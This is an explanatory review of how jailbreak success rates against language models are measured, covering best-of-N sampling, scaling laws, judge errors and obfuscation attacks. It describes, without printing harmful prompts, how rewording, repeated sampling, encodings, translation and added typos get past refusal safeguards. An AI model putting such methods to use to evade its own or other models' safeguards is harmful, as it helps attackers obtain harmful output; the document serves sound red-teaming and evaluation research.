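Some attacks search step by step for a better wording instead of changing the request at random. Their success looks like evidence that wording matters more than luck. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of that success comes from the search.

Beyer and colleagues ran five such attacks on four small open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. The usual practice is to run a long search and then take one response at temperature 0. They also sampled many responses, at temperature 0.7, to the wordings the search had passed through. One search step took between 35 and 392 times as much computing as sampling one more response. Moving part of a fixed computing budget from searching to sampling raised the share of requests that succeeded by up to 37 percentage points, or let an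 attacker match the original success rate with as little as a hundredth of the computing.

Most of the searches barely improved the wording. Beyer and colleagues took 50 samples from the wording at each step of five attacks. Only one attack, and to a lesser extent a second, consistently did better with later wordings than with its first. Attacks that seem to refine a prompt may therefore succeed largely because they collect many responses along the way. Taking all the samples from the final wording or spreading them across many steps also made little difference.

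This supports the chance view more strongly than the random rewordings do, but the same experiments also show that more samples don't always make up for a better wording. On Llama 3.1 8B, repeating the plain request succeeded for 46% of requests with 50 samples and for 65% with 1,000. The best search for a better wording reached 84% with 50.

The search mainly reduced refusals. Among non-refusals, the share the judge scored as highly harmful stayed about the same, so a better wording made an answer more likely but not more harmful.

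### Repeating a wording that worked

If success depended only on chance in the response, a wording that had succeeded once would succeed no more often when repeated than any other wording of the same request. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful wording another 100 times. The table gives the average share of repeats that succeeded.

| Target model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
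| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

The paper gives several averages for these repeats, from about 20% to 32% at temperature 1, so the figures for each model are more reliable than any overall figure.

These rates are much higher than they would be if all rewordings of a request worked equally well, though Hughes and colleagues stress how low they are, and most repeats did fail. Of the requests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet eventually answered, 57% took more than 50 attempts. If all rewordings of such a request were equally good, each would work at most about one time in 50, or 2%. Suppose the wordings for the other 43% of requests worked on every repeat, which is surely too generous. The average would then be about 44%, still below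 the measured 46%. This calculation is rough, but it shows that a random change sometimes produces a wording that works far better than the others.

When repeated at temperature 0, most wordings worked either nearly every time or almost never. Those that almost never worked had presumably succeeded earlier on an unlikely draw, when a refusal was still the most probable response. Some successes therefore came from luck in finding a good wording, and others from luck in getting an answer to a poor one.

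### Some requests are harder than others

The same requests tend to take the most attempts on different models, which is also hard to explain by chance. Hughes and colleagues ranked the 159 requests on each model by how many attempts each one took, with those that never succeeded tied for last. They compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.6 to 0.8 between most pairs of models. It would be close to 0 if every request had the same chance of success.

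Hughes and colleagues also repeated the attack on GPT-4o mini with different seeds. The rankings of requests by difficulty from these runs correlated at 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings from two different models often matched almost as closely as those from repeated runs on one model. The exception was a Llama model with a defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output. Its ranking correlated with the others at only 0.3 to 0.5, and they suggest that the defence gives a different kind of protection.

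The number of attempts was much less stable than the ranking, and often varied by several orders of magnitude for the same request. Luck alone would produce some of this variation. If a request has a fixed 1% chance of success on each attempt, about one run in twenty will succeed within 5 attempts, and about one in twenty will need more than 300. A red team that reports success after 12 attempts has therefore learned little about the underlying probability.

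The rankings don't explain why a request is hard. Some requests may look more harmful to the model. Others may need a long technical answer that a model rarely gets right however the request is worded, so few responses pass the judge even when the model doesn't refuse.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

The any-of-N rates in the first table rise quickly and then slow down. Hughes and colleagues fitted them with

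−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where ASR is the any-of-N rate, and a and b are constants for each model. This is a power law, in which multiplying N by ten always multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) is 0.89 after 100 attempts, 0.47 after 1,000 and 0.25 after 10,000, using natural logarithms. Each step multiplies it by about 0.53, which makes b about 0.28.

The slope b was similar for many models, while a varied considerably. A defence could lower the whole curve, so that reaching a given success rate takes more attempts, or flatten it, so that extra attempts help less. A reply in *best of n jailbreaking*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, points out that circuit breaking changes the slope a little. Training on examples of another attack only lowered the curve.

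Hughes and colleagues also used the law to forecast success rates. From the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the rates for text attacks after 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were too low for models with high final rates, partly because the calculation gave no chance of success to any request that had failed in all of the first 1,000 attempts. When they gave these requests a small chance, the forecasts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, but two forecasts for image attacks were too high by 26 and 32 points.

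If every attempt at a request has the same chance p of succeeding, the probability that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used the data from Hughes and colleagues to confirm that individual requests behave this way. Yet the average over all 159 requests follows a power law on most models.

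The average slows down because p differs from request to request. Easy requests succeed early and leave behind those with lower chances, so the average rises more slowly even though each request's chance per attempt stays the same. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild assumptions, no other density near zero produces that power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every request succeeded within the budget, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the curve, and it rose faster than a power law.

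### A worked example with the Beta distribution

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe such a spread. It assigns a density to every probability between 0 and 1, has two parameters, α and β, and has an average of α/(α + β). Beta(1, 99) has an average of 0.01, with many requests below that and a few well above it. Its density is 99(1 − p)^98. A request remains unbroken if none of its N attempts has succeeded. Averaging (1 − p)^N over the distribution means integrating 99(1 − p)^(98+N) from 0 to 1, which gives

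unbroken share = 99/(99 + N).

The table compares this with a set of requests that all have p = 0.01.

| Attempts per request | Broken if every p = 0.01 | Broken with Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 91% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 99% |

The two sets look identical to a tester who makes one attempt at each request, and almost identical after ten attempts at each. After 1,000 attempts, almost every request in one set has succeeded at least once, while 9% of those in the other still have not.

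Repeated failures are evidence that a request has a lower chance of success than first assumed. After 100 failures, the distribution for that request becomes Beta(1, 199), and its average chance falls from 1% to 0.5%.

For other values the unbroken share is

Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. When N is large, this is close to a constant times N^(−α), so α sets how quickly the unbroken share falls. With α = 1, halving it takes twice as many attempts. With α = 0.3, it takes about ten times as many.

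### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the Beta distribution to forecast success from a small test. They made 100 attempts at each HarmBench request and estimated the distribution's α parameter from how many succeeded. To forecast the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, they multiplied the share unbroken after 100 by (100/N)^α. For example, if 40% of requests were unbroken after 100 attempts and α was 0.5, the forecast for 1,000 attempts would be 40% × 0.1^0.5, or about 13%.

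They compared the Beta method with a simpler one that treats each request's observed success rate as its real chance of success per attempt, and so predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. Across three attacks, two target models and two judges, the simple method's forecasts of the success rate after 1,000 attempts were off by 12.04 percentage points on average, compared with 1.66 for the Beta method. For random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 92.6%, the Beta forecast 89.4% and the simple forecast 77.2%. Halving the number of requests from 159 to 80 raised the Beta method's average error only slightly, from 1.7 to 2.1 points.

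The success of these forecasts supports a version of the chance view in which attempts at one request behave much like independent draws, but the odds of success differ widely between requests.

A test with a single attempt per request can rank attacks in the wrong order. On GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse on a single attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that makes another model comply. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM, and after 1,000 their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. Beyer and colleagues saw a similar reversal between target models. Gemma 3 1B resisted one attack better than Llama 3.1 8B with one sample per request, but worse with 50.

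### Whether the curve is really a power law

A Beta distribution is a convenient assumption, but other shapes can fit the same early data. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran fitted success against computing power with a saturating exponential, a curve that approaches a ceiling. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that the unbroken share followed a power law for plain requests but fell faster when they added text designed to weaken refusal. To describe the faster decline, they multiplied the power law by an exponential term, e^(−μN), which appears when even the safest request has some minimum chance of an unsafe answer. If that minimum were 1%, μ would be about 0.01. The faster decline was clear on Llama-3.2-3B, while a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law under attack.

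Biroli disputes both parts of this description with a model borrowed from the physics of glass, in which particles stay trapped until a random jolt carries them over a barrier. Here, the barrier stands between a refusal and an unsafe answer. The chance that a particular wording succeeds on one attempt is

p = e^(−c − h/T),

where T is the temperature. The fixed barrier c belongs to the request and is the same for all its wordings. The barrier h is random and differs with each wording. Both kinds of luck therefore have a place in the formula. Rewording draws a new h, and sampling again gives another try at the same h.

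If an attacker tries N wordings and takes M samples from each, the chance that a request remains unbroken is

[average of (1 − p)^M over wordings]^N.

In the earlier example, where one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do, the average in brackets is 0.99 whatever M is, so only new wordings help. Where every wording has the same 1% chance, the formula becomes 0.99^(NM), and sampling the same wording again helps as much as trying a new one. The models Biroli tested fell between these two cases. The first few samples from a wording helped about as much as new wordings, and later ones helped less.

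The formula can also show what safety training changes. For a typical request, e^(−c) is the highest success rate that any wording can reach. Biroli's fitted averages give a value of about 57% for a Qwen model before it was trained as an assistant, and about 12% afterwards. That training lowered the odds for every wording, which is a different effect from learning to refuse particular forms.

In Biroli's model, the per-attempt rates of different requests follow a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard requests than any power law needs. The exponent should therefore keep rising as N grows. With a Beta distribution, the exponent also starts low but levels off at α. Biroli measured an exponent of about 0.1 after 2 wordings and more than 2 after a few hundred, with no sign of levelling off.

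He then fitted the model to the first 100 wordings of each of 400 requests and predicted the share of requests that would remain unbroken after up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, his predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta method of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 on one and almost 2 on the other. The shares being predicted were already small, below one in a thousand on one of the models, so someone who only wants to know whether 90% or 95% of requests will succeed could use either method. The figures from Hughes and colleagues are inconclusive, because a fixed power law fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet well from 100 to 10,000 attempts.

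Biroli attributes the exponential decline to the finite size of the test set. Once every request but the hardest has been broken, the curve follows that one request, and the chance that a single request remains unbroken always falls exponentially with repeated attempts. When he took smaller random subsets of the 400 requests, the decline began earlier, as this explanation predicts. It could also account for the results of Halder and colleagues, since added text that weakens refusal would raise the hardest request's chance of success and make the decline visible sooner. The mathematics is the same in both accounts, which differ on whether the minimum chance of success is a property of the attacked model or of the requests in the test.

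Taken literally, the trap model's formula gives every wording no chance of success at temperature 0, because h/T grows without limit as T approaches 0. But Hughes and colleagues found that at temperature 0, random rewording kept most of its effect and many wordings worked nearly every time. The model therefore can't be a complete account of how wording affects refusal. It may still describe temperatures near 1 well, and Biroli used it to predict results at four temperatures it had not been fitted on.

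Biroli's absolute numbers also depend heavily on the judge used to label responses as harmful. His main judge, Granite, flagged 4.4% of the responses, while HarmBench's own classifier flagged 0.3% of them. In a blind check of responses from one Qwen model, a human reader agreed with only 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. The shape of the curve held up when he repeated the analysis with the stricter labels, but up to 43 of the 400 requests then failed in all 10,000 wordings.

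## The view that much of the variation is produced by the measurement

One of Biroli's judges flagged about fifteen times as many responses as the other did in the same set. If the choice of judge can matter that much, some of the reported differences between wordings, attacks and models may come from how researchers count successes. Chouldechova and colleagues made a detailed case for this view in a position paper at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They argue that attack success rates often can't support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

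### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they treat these figures as estimates of survival rates in a wider population. Statisticians call such an unknown rate an estimand. Doctors would learn very little from a trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however many patients it had, because the two estimands differ.

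An attack success rate is also an estimate. What it estimates depends on a threat model, which has three parts:

- a success criterion, meaning an ideal rule for deciding whether a response is harmful
- a distribution of the requests that attackers might make
- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access to the model and the number of attempts.

Testers can't apply the ideal rule or see the whole distribution, so they use a judge instead of the rule and a list of test requests instead of the distribution.

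Chouldechova and colleagues say that two success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate. The second, measurement validity, is that each reported rate accurately estimates its own estimand. If either condition fails, a larger sample won't fix the problem, because it only makes a misleading figure more precise.

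Running the same test on two systems doesn't guarantee comparable scores. If the test questions have leaked into a newer model's training data, its score no longer measures the same thing as the older model's. Comparable scores also don't always require identical tests. Measuring toxic speech in Canada requires one definition of toxicity but different tests in English and French.

### The best of 392 responses against one

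Chouldechova and colleagues' main example comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. The other, GCG, searches for a string of text to add to the request. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

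For each request, Generation Exploitation took eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and the judge assessed that one. GCG ran for 500 steps and then took a single response, using the last string it had found. The 89% is therefore close to an any-of-392 rate, while the 31% is a per-attempt rate. (Chouldechova and colleagues checked that using the scoring model, instead of letting the judge see all 392 responses, lowered the rate only modestly.)

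Over 392 independent attempts, a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. A method that almost always fails could therefore score higher than one that works 31% of the time. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but these two figures don't show that it is. A fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, using strings from different steps of its search.

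Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the sampling settings mattered. Using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, they took 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at each of the 49 settings. The average per-attempt rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose as the settings made sampling more random.

Both results are possible because an average doesn't show how much requests differ. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts. More random sampling therefore helped an attacker who could ask 49 times but made little difference to one who asked once.

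### Plain requests as a baseline

If extra attempts can raise a success rate this much, a jailbreak needs to outperform the plain request repeated the same number of times. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models and counted a request as successful if any of about 50 attempts worked, but their baseline gave each plain request only one attempt. Even so, 31% of the plain requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in their comparison.

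Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same plain requests 50 attempts each at temperature 2.0, and 83% succeeded. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on this model, and most others had scored below 60%. The two groups used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But repeating the plain request seems to have done about as well as the best jailbreak and better than most.

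Many of the 160 requests weren't harmful, so the 83% doesn't show that the model gave harmful help with 83% of them. Some in the adult-content category asked for dating-app tips or asked how subscriptions on adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably break it in seven, and clearly not break it in two. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something. Even a perfectly safe model should answer some of these requests, and a judge that counts answers as successes would still give it a high score.

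The choice of requests also affects comparisons between topics. Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest of any category. If the political requests were milder than those about crime, the higher rate does not show which topic the models' safeguards cover better.

### Equal numbers of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts could reverse a ranking of jailbreaks. They tested eight jailbreaks with 50 harmful requests on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B). On Vicuna, an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction succeeded on 32% of requests, with one response per request. A rewriting attack succeeded on 64%, but it ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each.

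The researchers then limited both attacks to five responses per request. The fiction attack's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. This shows that either attack can outperform the other by a wide margin, depending on the set-up. It doesn't isolate the effect of the number of attempts, because the rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, allowing each attack the same number of responses from the target model. Every response counted towards this budget, including refusals, blocked responses and any that an attack used for warming up. An attack stopped when the judge recorded a success or the budget ran out. The paper plotted the any-of-k rate for budgets of up to 100 responses.

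In the attack known as TAP, a second model writes and prunes a tree of possible prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a higher success rate than the random rewording of Hughes and colleagues after five responses (60.5% to 43.5%), but a lower one after 100 (91.5% to 96.0%). Across five target models, random rewording averaged 81.3% after 100 responses, higher than six of the seven attacks that use a model to write prompts. But results differed widely between models, and on GPT-4o random rewording reached 54.5% while TAP reached 85.0%.

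Some attacks reached high success rates with few attempts. An attack with five fixed encodings, each tried once, succeeded on 88.5% of requests on average. A rewriting attack reached 98.7% with about four responses per request from the target model. But it often called its own rewriting model several times before sending anything to the target, so an attacker with limited computing might prefer another method.

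He and colleagues track those extra calls separately, but their budget doesn't cover the length of the responses, the price, or the human work of designing a template. They set the target models to temperature 0, where repeating an identical prompt has little effect, and their main comparison doesn't include plain requests. That comparison therefore can't show how much of each success rate an attacker could get by repetition, which is the baseline Chouldechova and colleagues call for.

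Comparing attacks that unfold over a conversation requires equalising more things. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave five such attacks the same number of turns, retries and starting strategies, and some lost much of their advantage. Even under equal limits, each attack's settings can vary. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue that the success rate of one version of an attack is incomplete, because other versions can succeed on requests that it misses.

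### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Equal budgets make two estimands comparable, but a judge can still measure one less accurately than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this effect with a short formula. Let a be the real success rate, the share of responses that meet the ideal criterion. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it flags.

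Out of 1,000 responses, 1,000a are real successes, and the judge flags TPR × 1,000a of them. The other 1,000(1 − a) are failures, and it flags FPR × 1,000(1 − a) of those. Adding the two and dividing by 1,000 gives

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

This version assumes one attempt per request and the same error rates for every response from a given system. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two systems are equally safe and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The TPR and FPR in the table follow from their figures for accuracy and reported success.

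| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real success rate (a) | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes that the judge flags (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures that the judge flags (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

For system B, the calculation is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. System A looks safer by 14 percentage points only because the judge misses more of its harmful responses and raises fewer false alarms.

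Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response but rarely did so with other models. In the same paper, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models.

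If testers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the real success rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives 50% for both systems in the table. But testers would have to measure the error rates separately for each model and attack, by having people label responses from each.

False positives matter more when an attack gets many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failures as successes. If these errors are independent and each request gets 50 attempts, the judge will flag at least one response for 39.5% of requests, even if the attack never works. The next table extends this example to requests with some real chance of success, using a judge that also catches 90% of real successes.

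| Real chance of success per attempt | Real any-of-50 rate | Reported any-of-50 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 39.5% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 61.5% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The judge's mistakes matter most for the hardest requests, which need the most attempts, and barely matter for easy ones, which succeed within 50 attempts anyway. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misclassifies one kind of odd response will probably do so every time, so its errors may be concentrated in the few requests that produce such responses.

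### The same attacks under different judges

Nguyen and colleagues scored their eight attacks in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counted a response as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second used a classifier that Huang and colleagues had trained on human preferences. The third used a Qwen3 model that followed the written criteria of StrongREJECT, a published method for scoring responses by whether they refuse and how specific and convincing they are. The table shows the share of successes among 150 combinations of request and model.

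| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Layers of fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Search for an added string (GCG) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third, partly because some Vicuna responses only translated the request back into English. When the request was for a letter making false accusations, for instance, the final response was one garbled sentence repeating the request. Keyword matching counted it as a success because it contained no refusal phrase.

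The third judge, Qwen3, was stricter about translation but more lenient on some other attacks. It counted 56 successes for the fiction attack, where the classifier counted none. With persuasion on Vicuna, it passed all 50 requests, while keyword matching passed only 46. For each of the other four requests, every response contained a refusal phrase, but Qwen3 accepted at least one response. The accepted responses may have apologised and then helped, or Qwen3 may have been wrong. It was a poor choice to judge the persuasive prompts because the same model had written them.

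Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and several other limits. They tested three small models on 50 requests, did not repeat the complete experiment, and did not check the Qwen3 judge against human labels. The 2.7% is therefore only an estimate by another judge, not the real success rate, although the translated responses make it far more believable than 96%.

Security teams face the same problem when they use a scanner, a program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports a success rate for each. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a popular open-source scanner whose built-in judges mostly match fixed patterns of text. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and used Grok 4.1 to judge the same responses. Grok's verdicts differed from Garak's on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the categories, and on more than half of responses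 in six.

They then used GPT-5.2 as a reference. In the 22 unstable categories, the built-in judges agreed with it on 72% of responses and Grok on 89%. In one category, the built-in judge agreed with GPT-5.2 only 2% of the time, so its success rate was close to 100% minus the reference's. A reported success rate could move by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. The reference was itself a model, but it matched the first author's labels on 93% of a sample of 200 responses.

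Responses to encoded prompts were among the hardest to score. No judge agreed with the reference on more than 79.3% of them. Four of the reference's own ten false positives in the human check also came from this category, mostly because it counted partly decoded text as complete. Success rates for obfuscation may therefore be less reliable than those for other attacks, even with a good judge.

### Checking judges against people

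When two judges disagree, one may be wrong, or they may be applying different definitions. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels for the same 596 responses. By majority vote, the human labellers found about 45% of them harmful. The last column is derived from the error rates that Gao reports.

| Judge | Share of harmful responses that it flagged | Success rate that it would report |
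|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 3% |

The same responses could therefore produce a success rate of 3% or 53%. The lower three judges are small general-purpose models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger or better-instructed models might do much better. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage because its developers built this set of responses to test it.

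In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) found smaller differences between six published judges. The best on 400 responses with human labels was JADES, which splits a request into parts and scores each one. It was 92.3% accurate and flagged 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes. On a second set of 330 responses, which contained no outright refusals, it was 95.2% accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench, another standard test set, was 85.5% accurate on the second set, but more than a third of the responses it flagged were false alarms. Both sets were in English, and each came from a group that had developed one of the six judges.

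Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reached a much bleaker conclusion. They ran five attacks on four open models and collected 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside this count, apparently by mistake.) The labellers did not require the information to be correct, so factual errors can't explain the low figure.

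Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a balanced part of this collection, in which half the responses were harmful. Their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. One of the four, the HarmBench classifier, had been 90% accurate in Gao's test and 88% accurate on Mu's first set. On responses to Schwinn and colleagues' plain requests, it was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for a larger Gemma model.

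Part of this gap comes from the choice of responses. The first judge had removed everything it labelled safe, including most of the obvious refusals that other judges classify correctly. It had misclassified all the remaining failures, so other judges were probably more likely to misclassify them too. But the lack of refusals can't explain the whole gap, since the best judges in Mu's comparison did well without them. Some attacks also produce distorted text that rarely appears in ordinary tests of judges.

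The low accuracy therefore doesn't apply to all responses, but it matters for attacks that make thousands of attempts and stop at the first flagged response. In one comparison, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed, and random rewording fell from the highest rate to the lowest. This correction is rough when a request has several flagged responses, because the attack succeeds if even one of them is real.

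Adding judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. For some requests in this collection, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. In Erez and colleagues' test, a majority vote of three models was 88.1% accurate, slightly worse than the best model alone.

### Successes that people have confirmed

Measurement error can't explain successes that people have read and confirmed. Wei and colleagues' Base64 result for GPT-4 is one example, because they sorted the responses by hand. They used the same model, requests and sorting method for plain text, so the comparison meets both of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions reasonably well, although 32 requests is a small sample.

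Hughes and colleagues also checked their flagged responses by hand, though they accepted incomplete answers. We therefore can't assume that the false positives Schwinn and colleagues found for random rewording also apply to the original results. Rewording and plain repetition had the same number of attempts, so extra attempts can't explain why rewording did better.

Nguyen and colleagues' test of plain repetition gives a rough idea of how much the judge can inflate the measured success rate. They sent each of 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times at temperature 0.8. With one attempt per request, none of the three judges had recorded a success. With 100 attempts, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the trained classifier and 50% under the written criteria. One of the researchers read the responses and put the rate at about 42%. This check was informal and had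 no fixed criteria, but it suggests that more than half of the successes under keyword matching were false and that repetition still got real answers to about 20 of the 50 requests.

Using a panel of judges is a cheaper test than human review. When Zhang, Wei and colleagues counted only the successes on which three judges agreed, the success rates of some attacks fell sharply, while others fell less. The attacks whose rates fell less are less likely to owe their success to one lenient judge, although several judges can make the same mistake.

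Judges also miss real successes. The three general-purpose models in Gao's test missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful responses, so correcting their errors would raise the success rate. Measurement error alone is therefore not a reason to think that models are safer than reported.

Chouldechova and colleagues criticize comparisons between rates. They exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", where the aim is to find an example of a failure rather than to estimate how common it is. One harmful response that a person has confirmed is enough for that purpose, whatever success rate a judge would have reported.

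## Whether obfuscation still works on current models

The best-known successes of obfuscation involve models that their developers have since replaced. In 2023, researchers collected jailbreak prompts from websites and online forums and tried them on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The prompts worked on 68.5% of attempts against the March version, 67.1% against the June version and 10.3% against the November version. The November version refused even to add one and one when a jailbreak prompt accompanied the question, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts.

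Adding typos to the jailbreak prompts was enough to get past the safeguard. Altering 10% of the words raised the success rate of the most effective prompt from 47.7% to 85.7%. The average over all the prompts rose from 10.3% to 27.9%, and altering only 5% of the words raised it further, to 38.8%. A safeguard that depends on recognising a known text is clearly fragile. But the harmful questions that came with the prompts had no typos added, so these results don't show whether a model will answer a misspelled request with no jailbreak around it.

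*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested that more directly. Four of the 17 attacks it compared were forms of obfuscation. The table shows the share of its 160 requests that each model answered.

| Form of the request | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Six other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38% | 44% | 31–52% |
| Base64 | 49% | 14% | 0–15% |
| Base64, with instructions on how to answer | 74% | 31% | 4–21% |
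| Zulu | 76% | 79% | 1–21% |
| Split into fragments, with synonyms | 79% | 80% | 32–85% |

On the six other models, encoding a request or translating it into Zulu made an answer less likely than asking plainly. Many of these requests were mild enough for a model to answer anyway, so putting them in a form the model couldn't read only reduced the chance of an answer. Chu and colleagues attribute the high rates on the two OpenAI models to their wider training, which let them read forms the others could not. The attack that split requests into fragments kept them in English and worked to some extent on all eight models.

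### Two Claude models from 2026

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran a much larger test on two recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. It put each of 7,826 harmful requests into six fixed forms, using methods such as encoding the request, splitting it up or wrapping it in a template. In 46,956 attempts on each model, it confirmed 80 successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5.

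A scoring model first flagged responses that looked harmful, and a panel of five judge models then evaluated those. A response counted as a success if at least four of the five classified it as harmful. Across all the attacks in the study, the strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the flagged responses as harmful, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. The panel did not evaluate harmful responses that the scoring model missed, so the real success rates may be somewhat higher than the published ones.

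The researchers also tried two other attacks on the same requests. One was a persuasion attack, in which a model rewrote each request once to give it a plausible justification. The other was an adaptive search, TAP, the tree-search attack that He and colleagues also tested. The institute later ran both attacks on Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, but did not repeat the static obfuscation.

| Attack and unit of counting | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
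|---|---|---|---|
| Static obfuscation, share of attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Static obfuscation, share of requests (maximum) | 1.0% | 0.2% | not run |
| Persuasion, share of requests | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search, share of requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The second row is calculated from the first. If the 80 successes on Opus 4.8 all came from different requests, static obfuscation broke 80 of 7,826 requests, or 1.0%. If they came from as few requests as possible, with all six forms working on most of them, it broke only 14, or 0.2%. Counted by request, adaptive search was therefore at least eight times as effective as static obfuscation. Comparing its 8.5% with the 0.17% success rate per attempt would give a misleading figure of 50 times.

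Adaptive search also had more tries at each request, but on the two Fable models about half of its successes came in the first of up to three rounds. Long searches were therefore not the main reason for its lead. One round can contain several prompts, however, so a first-round success may have taken more than one attempt.

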